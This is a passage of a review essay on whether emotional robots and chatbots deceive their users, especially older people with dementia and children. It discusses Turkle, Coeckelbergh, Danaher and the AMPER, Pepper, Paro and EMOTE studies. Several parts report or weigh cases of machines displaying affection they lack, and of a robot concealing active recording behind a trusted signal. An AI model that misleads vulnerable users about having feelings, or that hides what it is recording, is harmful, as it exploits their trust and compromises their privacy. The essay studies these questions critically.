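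Turkle's 2026 book, *Artificial Intimacy*, extends the argument to chatbots. In an interview with Perfas (2026), *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, Turkle traces a line from Tamagotchis, Furbies, Aibos and Paros to today's chatbots. People were ready to love the early robots they nurtured and to think that the robots loved them back. Turkle now calls using the first person "the original sin of chatbots", because there is no "I" there and nobody who cares. In an interview with Hayes (2026), *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, Turkle warns that we start to judge human interactions "by what the chatbot can deliver".

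*Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026) describes vivid examples from the book. An eight-year-old boy in Chicago uses the same phone to talk to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT, and regards them as the same kind of thing. Teachers describe students who don't seem able to put themselves in another child's place. But teachers' impressions can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of phones, social media or the pandemic, and Turkle also blames social media for part of the change.

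One reply to Turkle is that many lonely people have nobody else to talk to. Turkle told Perfas that this shortage is partly a political choice to cut funds for therapy and social work while putting resources into data centres. That may be a fair criticism of governments, but it doesn't help someone who is lonely now and would like to hold a robot seal.

### Can a displayed emotion be false?

Two philosophers think the charge of deception is confused. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, Mark Coeckelbergh separates the charge into three claims and answers each.

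- **Robots intend to deceive.** Coeckelbergh replies that today's robots have no intentions, and that their designers usually want people to communicate easily with them. Even intentional illusions can be acceptable, as in children's films with talking rabbits.
- **Their emotions are not real.** People happily respond to artificial emotions in films and games. The demand that emotions express a true inner self is a modern, Romantic one that other traditions don't share.
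- **They pretend to be something they are not.** A robot can appear as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and it isn't obvious that the first appearance is the real one. It is also paternalistic to tell people who enjoy talking to a robot that their experience is an illusion.

The first reply doesn't affect the Sharkeys, who had already stopped requiring that deception be intentional. The third is the least convincing. If Jean is deciding whether to confide in a robot, she needs to know whether it can care what happens to her, and whether it can care doesn't depend on which room it is in. Coeckelbergh is also more cautious in practice than in theory. He advises designers to avoid provoking accusations of deception if they want people to trust their robots, and he agrees that using robots to reduce human contact in elder care is a moral problem.

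Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, responds to Turkle by name. He distinguishes three ways a robot might mislead people. It might misrepresent the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment. It might suggest that it has an inner state it lacks, such as affection. Or it might conceal a capacity it has.

Turkle objects to robots' displays of affection, but Danaher argues that these are usually not deceptive. On his view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, we can judge whether a partner's love is genuine only from the partner's behaviour, so if a robot consistently behaves as if it cares, we should treat its care as genuine too. Inconsistent behaviour would be evidence that its care is not genuine, while a limited range of behaviour would make its affection incomplete but not false.

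The argument's weakness is that we often know more about a robot than about a partner. Someone who has read the rule that lifts the office robot's mouth when a number passes 0.30 has evidence about its smile that no one has about a spouse's. Danaher would reply that facts about how a robot is built should not outweigh complete and consistent behaviour, but Paro and EMYS fall far short of that standard.

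Aylett could not easily use Danaher's defence of emotional displays, which allows that they might be true. The depiction argument depends on users knowing that the displays are make-believe, and Aylett and Vargas warn against crediting machines with human qualities they lack.

Danaher objects much more strongly to concealment. His example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. He calls this betrayal, because the robot hides what it is doing by using a signal that people trust. The same would apply to a companion robot that closed its eyes as if asleep while its microphone stayed on. Even a user who didn't believe the robot had feelings might say something they would never have said if they had known it was listening. In the LIREC film, Aylett worries that a robot would repeat what people had told it in confidence, which is closer to this problem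 than to false affection.

### Grading what a robot claims

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, draw on the Sharkeys to propose a scale for designers. At Level 0, a system doesn't claim any human qualities. At Level 1, it has humanlike features but makes clear that it is a machine. At Level 2, it refers to itself as "I", speaks as if it has its own aims, and doesn't correct people who believe it. At Level 3, it claims emotions, desires or a lasting self.

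A plain robot vacuum cleaner is at Level 0. If it says "I love to vacuum!" it is at Level 3, but if it adds that it is a robot and can't really love things, it is at Level 1. Babel and colleagues want Level 1 to be the norm. They would consider Level 2 where there is a strong reason, such as helping children to learn, and Level 3 only in rare emergencies. They want informed consent at every level, through a proper dialogue with the user or a guardian.

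The scale is easy to use because a designer can apply it to a script without interviewing anyone. But this means it measures only what a system claims, while the Sharkeys say we should look at what users believe. "I'd love to hear about your wedding" would count as Level 3 even if everyone in the room took it as a courtesy, and so would a puppet's declaration of love.

Babel and colleagues might allow Level 3 in two cases, one of which is suicide prevention, where a machine might say "I will miss you if you die". Turkle uses the same situation to show that the pretence is empty, telling Perfas that a chatbot "doesn't care if you cook pasta or kill yourself". Both could be right, because the machine's sentence might keep someone alive until a human arrives even though it is untrue.

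### How far apart are they?

Aylett is closer to the Sharkeys on what counts as deception than their different conclusions suggest. The 2023 position paper also uses the user's belief as the test. Turkle's test is stricter. She writes that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception". The fiction argument is a good reply to this, because a ventriloquist's dummy also says "I" and few people would call that deception.

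They disagree more sharply about knowing pretence. Aylett and the Sharkeys accept that people can enjoy treating a machine as if it understood them, and that this can be harmless. Turkle thinks the harm can occur even when the user knows the truth, so showing that nobody has a false belief doesn't answer her objection. Aylett could reply that people have long confided in diaries and cried over novels without expecting less of their friends. Turkle could answer that a diary doesn't compete with friends, because it never seems to listen. Which of them is right depends on how people behave after years of talking to machines, which Turkle's anecdotes can't establish.

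Aylett's earlier and later work differ on whether companionship is a proper aim for robots. LIREC set out to build long-term companions, but the 2023 paper rejects offering its character as one. That brings Aylett closer to Turkle, who objects to any machine as a companion. The Sharkeys are now arguably more permissive than either. They would accept a robot companion for an older person if there were convincing evidence that it did more good than harm, and they particularly like robot pets that get people talking to each other.

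All of them think vulnerable users are owed special care, but they disagree about what it involves. Aylett and her co-authors promise to monitor users as they test the app. The Sharkeys want evidence before anyone puts a robot into general use with such people. These positions are compatible if the monitoring takes place in a trial that could stop the project, but not if it begins after the product is on sale.

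Turkle asks for a human listener. AMPER partly meets this request, because Jean's daughter would be sitting beside her. However, the woman with Paro also had people beside her, and they stepped back. To satisfy Turkle, the app would have to get Jean talking to her daughter, with the character saying less as the conversation went on.

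## What happens when older people and children use these machines?

The AMPER team has begun testing the app, though not yet with people like Jean. *Dementia Care Research and Psychosocial Factors*, an abstract from December 2025, describes how 18 pairs of healthy older adults used it for the first time.

AMPER presents pictures, sound and video that suit the user's interests, and a character on the screen asks questions about them. It favours topics from when the user was between 10 and 30, a period people tend to remember unusually well. In the study, one member of each pair named some interests in advance. The pair then reminisced about three "stories", each with three images from a BBC archive, while the character read out questions that an AI system had written.

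The pairs spent an average of about four minutes on each story, but some talked for much longer than others (the standard deviation was over three and a half minutes). They found the app easy to use, with a median rating of 4 out of 5. How well people accepted it was not significantly related to their memory or cognitive ability, although the group was too small to detect anything but a fairly strong link.

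These are measures of acceptance and use. Time is also an ambiguous measure of how good a conversation is, because Jean spending four minutes telling her daughter about the wedding would count the same as spending four minutes telling the character.

People said in interviews that they wanted the character to have more personality. This could be awkward for the team, because the easiest way to give a character personality is to give it tastes, opinions and a past, and the 2023 position paper ruled out an invented life story.

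Healthy users can remember from one minute to the next that the character is a program, so testing them can't show whether people with dementia stay aware that it is fictional. A planned randomised trial will examine whether people with dementia accept the app as readily and whether it improves their memory of their own lives. Neither result would show what they believe about the character, so the team would need a separate measure to answer the question it raised in 2023.

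### Choosing a friendly face

*Case study in choosing a graphical character to support reminiscence therapy* (Matthew Aylett, Pappa and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team chose the character. Ruth Aylett is the last of its six authors. The process began with a workshop for nine stakeholders, including members of a Scottish network of dementia carers. The participants preferred an older, human-like character in a 3D cartoon style, and wanted it to seem friendly, kind, knowledgeable, amicable and trustworthy without looking like a stereotype.

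A team member then found 17 characters on the market. Five members of the team scored them independently and dropped the weakest, the most expensive and the hardest to animate, leaving eight. Healthy adults aged 59 to 87 rated these, with 26 judging the female characters and 28 the male ones. The team kept two female and two male characters.

The ratings for "friendly", "kind" and "amicable" rose and fell together so closely that the process in effect counted friendliness three times. Parra, Lim and colleagues (2025), whose co-authors include both Ayletts, say in *Co‐creation design of virtual agents for reminiscence therapy in dementia care* that the eight characters received high ratings. That is a generous description, since the average for trustworthiness was 87.6 out of a possible 130, or about 3.4 on a five-point scale.

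This work measured first impressions of a face. Users can't tell from a trustworthy appearance what happens to their memories, so it could encourage the misplaced trust that worried the team in 2023. The stakeholders' preference for cartoon faces may help, since these are harder to mistake for a person than realistic ones.

### Awareness that comes and goes

The closest evidence on false belief in dementia comes from studies of robots. In *Social Robots for People with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies from the previous ten years and collected what participants said and did. People often treated the robots as having bodies, intentions or minds, and alternated between awareness that the robot was artificial and the illusion that it was not. Features such as simulated breathing, playful movements, and an animal's shape and sounds might encourage the illusion.

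This supports the worry that Jean could take the same words as make-believe one day and as sincere the next. The evidence is indirect, because it consists of remarks and behaviour that carers and researchers noted down, and a person who asks a robot seal whether it is tired may be playing along. But it suggests that a single questionnaire at the end of a study would be a poor test, because it would not record what someone believed while stroking the seal.

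Wang and colleagues propose a new definition to fit these findings. A robot deceives someone, they argue, when quick, automatic thinking outweighs slower, deliberate reasoning, so that the person misinterprets what the robot is. By this definition, the same robot can deceive Jean at two o'clock and not at three. Deception also becomes harder to detect, since an observer can't see which kind of thinking is dominant.

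### Eight sessions with Pepper

Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, tried to measure emotional deception and attachment. Fourteen people aged 61 to 90, from two retirement villages, completed eight short sessions over four weeks with Pepper, a humanoid robot that taught them about the wonders of the world. For ten people, Pepper displayed emotion in four sessions and behaved neutrally in the other four. To appear happy, it spoke in a higher, faster voice, lifted its chin and moved its arms more widely. For the remaining four people, Pepper behaved neutrally in every session.

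The researchers inferred deception from questionnaires on how people perceived and accepted the robot. One statement was "Sometimes the robot seems to have real feelings". If people agreed more with such statements when Pepper displayed emotion, the display might be misleading them.

The ten people who had met the emotional Pepper rated it as more of a social being than the other four did (p = 0.046). But their ratings after the emotional sessions did not differ significantly from their ratings after the neutral ones. The second comparison is more informative because it compares people with themselves. The questionnaires also had 13 scales. If the display had no effect and the scales were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95<sup>13</sup>, or about 49%.

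The team measured attachment by adapting a questionnaire about consumer products, changing "I have a bond with this product" to "I have a bond with Pepper". Most people scored low or medium, and scores did not change significantly over time. Two people scored high after the first four sessions, and their scores stayed high. Four said they would miss Pepper, but two of these had low attachment scores, which casts doubt on the questionnaire.

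At the end, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three people said yes, but all three found it acceptable because they said a robot without emotions would have been less pleasant. Others said they knew it was a machine. People who can point out a deception are no longer fooled by it, so these answers are better evidence of opinion than of false belief. Two of the three who called Pepper deceptive were also the only two with high attachment scores. They seem to have grown attached to Pepper while knowing that its emotions were a display, as Berzuk and colleagues would expect.

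In *A New Perspective on Robot Ethics through Investigating Human–Robot Interactions*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021) report that their other measures did no better. On video, people laughed because they had badly misjudged the length of the Great Wall of China, not because of Pepper's emotions. Heart-rate data showed no difference between the two kinds of behaviour. A skin sensor that had worked on the researchers' colleagues gave unusable readings from the participants.

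The team concluded that there appear to be "no adequate tools" for determining the ethical impact of long-term interaction with social robots, and asked whether researchers should keep developing the robots without such tools. The question is fair, but this study was not a strong test of what the tools could detect. The researchers deliberately kept Pepper's emotions subtle and excluded data from two people who scored low on a cognitive test. A more expressive robot or a more vulnerable group might have produced a clearer result.

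### Less lonely, but uneasy

The evidence that robots help people is stronger than the evidence about what people believe. In *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (2013), Robinson and colleagues describe a randomised trial of Paro, the robot seal, at a nursing home in Auckland. Twenty residents had hour-long sessions with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks, and another 20 attended the home's normal activities. According to a review, *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, this was one of two studies to find that Paro reduced loneliness. The results for agitation are less encouraging. In another review, *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care*, three of five controlled trials of robot pets found small reductions and two found no significant difference.

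The Auckland trial measured benefit, but its results don't show whether residents thought Paro cared about them or whether its emotional display caused the benefit. Paro has a simple emotion model and can act happy, angry or sleepy, but it is also furry and gives people something to talk about. A trial registered in 2025, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)*, should help to separate these explanations. It compares three conditions: a LOVOT robot that moves around and initiates contact, a LOVOT that sits still and responds only to touch, and no robot. If the still LOVOT works as well as the active one, designers could offer the benefit with much less of the behaviour that suggests an inner life.

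Many people dislike the idea of being deceived, even if it might comfort them. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analysed a 2020 survey of 825 American adults, whose average age was 64. About 69% said they would be somewhat or very uncomfortable if they had dementia and their main supporter let them believe that an artificial companion was a real human. Almost as many doubted that a talking companion would make them feel less lonely.

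Among people aged 65 and over, 73% were uncomfortable, compared with 64% of younger people. Women were less comfortable than men, and people confident with computers were more comfortable than those who were not. Reporting memory problems made no significant difference.

This is a survey of opinion from an online group that was 95% white and unusually well educated. The question also concerned a more extreme mistake than the one at issue with AMPER or Paro. Someone could be horrified at the thought of mistaking a machine for a person but not mind thinking that a robot seal was pleased to see them.

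Wang and colleagues note that carers often go along with a false belief to spare someone distress, for example when a man mistakes his carer for his office assistant. Discussions of when this is acceptable mostly reflect the views of carers and researchers. The survey asked people about their own future care, which adds a point of view that carers' decisions can easily leave out. However, some replied that they couldn't predict how they would feel with dementia, and 16 thought they would have no opinion or would not care. Asking people early in the illness, and again later, would be more useful than asking healthy people to imagine having it.

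Care providers are trying these machines before these questions have been answered. *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (Galvez Trigo and Willis, 2026) describes a pilot with Age UK South Gloucestershire in which AI personas talk to older people who live alone. Volunteers help them learn the app, and the scheme is meant to supplement the waiting list for human befrienders. West Berkshire Council has been trying robotic pets in its care homes. The article also cites a review that found software for reading emotion from faces performed worst on older faces, so a companion that responds to mood may often misread an older user.

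### A tutor that couldn't hear

EMOTE, the robot tutor project that Aylett co-led at Heriot-Watt, depended on reading children's faces. Serholt (2017), who worked on the project in Sweden, describes it in detail in *Child–Robot Interaction in Education*. The tutor was the upper half of a small humanoid robot called NAO. It sat at a large touch table and taught map reading and sustainability to children aged about 10 to 13.

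Sensors estimated whether a pupil's feelings were pleasant or unpleasant, and how strong they were. The robot then offered more or less help. Aylett told Herald Scotland that it would try to motivate a pupil who looked bored, perhaps with a joke, and might suggest the compass to one who needed help. It didn't try to comfort pupils who were upset. NAO's face can't move, so the robot raised its arms to show happiness and changed the colour of its eyes.

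Much of its apparent understanding came from the task. A pupil might be told to go 500 metres east to a bus stop, and only one symbol on the map had the right direction, distance and landmark. If the pupil chose the wrong symbol, the software could work out which of these they had misjudged without knowing anything about their feelings.

Serholt says the sensors were there to "create the illusion that the robot was empathic". The project's researchers also wanted to find out whether children would become attached to such a robot, because they expected a bond to help the children learn. These aims are much closer to LIREC's than to those of the 2023 paper.

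In a study of 30 pupils over three sessions, the researchers told the pupils beforehand that the robot could not understand speech. The pupils answered it aloud anyway, especially when it asked if they were ready to begin. They also smiled in 30% of the moments that Serholt and a colleague analysed. These signs of engagement declined over time, though less than expected. Like returning a robot's greeting, answering its questions reveals little about what the pupils believed. In an earlier experiment, 25 pupils built a Lego house on instructions from either the robot or a human. They followed the instructions equally well in both cases, but they asked the human for help 1.69 times on average and never asked the robot.

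The evidence is better for false beliefs about what the robot could do. Serholt studied over 14 hours of video of six pupils, taken over about three months, and found 41 breakdowns in their interactions with the robot. Pupils told the robot that they were confused, or shrugged and pointed at the table. At first they seemed to think the robot could see where they pressed. Serholt traces most of the breakdowns to pupils expecting the robot to be an intelligent agent. The Sharkeys warn about people overestimating a machine's understanding in this way.

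The robot's failures gave pupils a chance to correct these beliefs. Pupils working alone became frustrated or asked a researcher for help, while those in pairs tended to make fun of the robot. A more capable tutor would be less annoying but would give children fewer chances to discover its limits.

The European Commission's reviewers warned the project that removing the robot might be sensitive if children had bonded with it. Serholt therefore brought the robot back to the Swedish school so that pupils could say goodbye, and gave each class a toy robot dog. This was a sensible precaution, but it did not measure how attached the children were.

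### What pupils and teachers wanted

In work from 2016, the project also surveyed 175 pupils in Sweden, Portugal and England. About 70% thought that classroom robots should express emotions and interpret pupils' emotions, and just over half thought they could become friends with one. But most did not think they could trust a robot, and did not want it to record them or grade their work. These wishes conflict, because a robot has to collect data on a pupil's expression to interpret it. Most pupils also thought that robots should be responsible for their own wrongdoing, a view that Aylett and Vargas reject.

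Teachers were more doubtful. Serholt, Barendregt and colleagues, in *Teachers' Views on the Use of Empathic Robotic Tutors in the Classroom* (2014), interviewed eight teachers, some of whom questioned whether a robot could read emotions or replace human contact. One in Scotland feared that pupils would quickly lose interest in a new gadget, while one in Sweden thought they would squabble less over the robot once everybody had tried it.

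A larger set of focus groups in 2014 brought together 77 practising and trainee teachers from Sweden, Portugal and the UK. They worried that children might become too attached to robots, prefer them to people, and later feel deceived. In *The case of classroom robots*, Serholt, Barendregt and colleagues (2017) report that participants found data on children's emotions more intrusive than the records schools already kept, partly because children would have no real choice about it. The groups had just watched clips from two science fiction films, including *I, Robot*, and were giving opinions about robots that most schools didn't have, so the study doesn't show how often these problems occur.

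Aylett's stated aim was to use robots "to help teachers – not substitute for them". In the same Herald Scotland article, Dave Watson of the trade union Unison objected that robots could not replace a human being's ability to detect emotion and give the right support, though he accepted that they might do some routine work. He was thinking of classroom assistants as well as teachers. Aylett's assurance doesn't mention assistants, whose jobs may be more exposed. One teacher in the 2014 interviews said that the robot would be "like an extra assistant", and liked the idea of not having to supervise pupils so closely.
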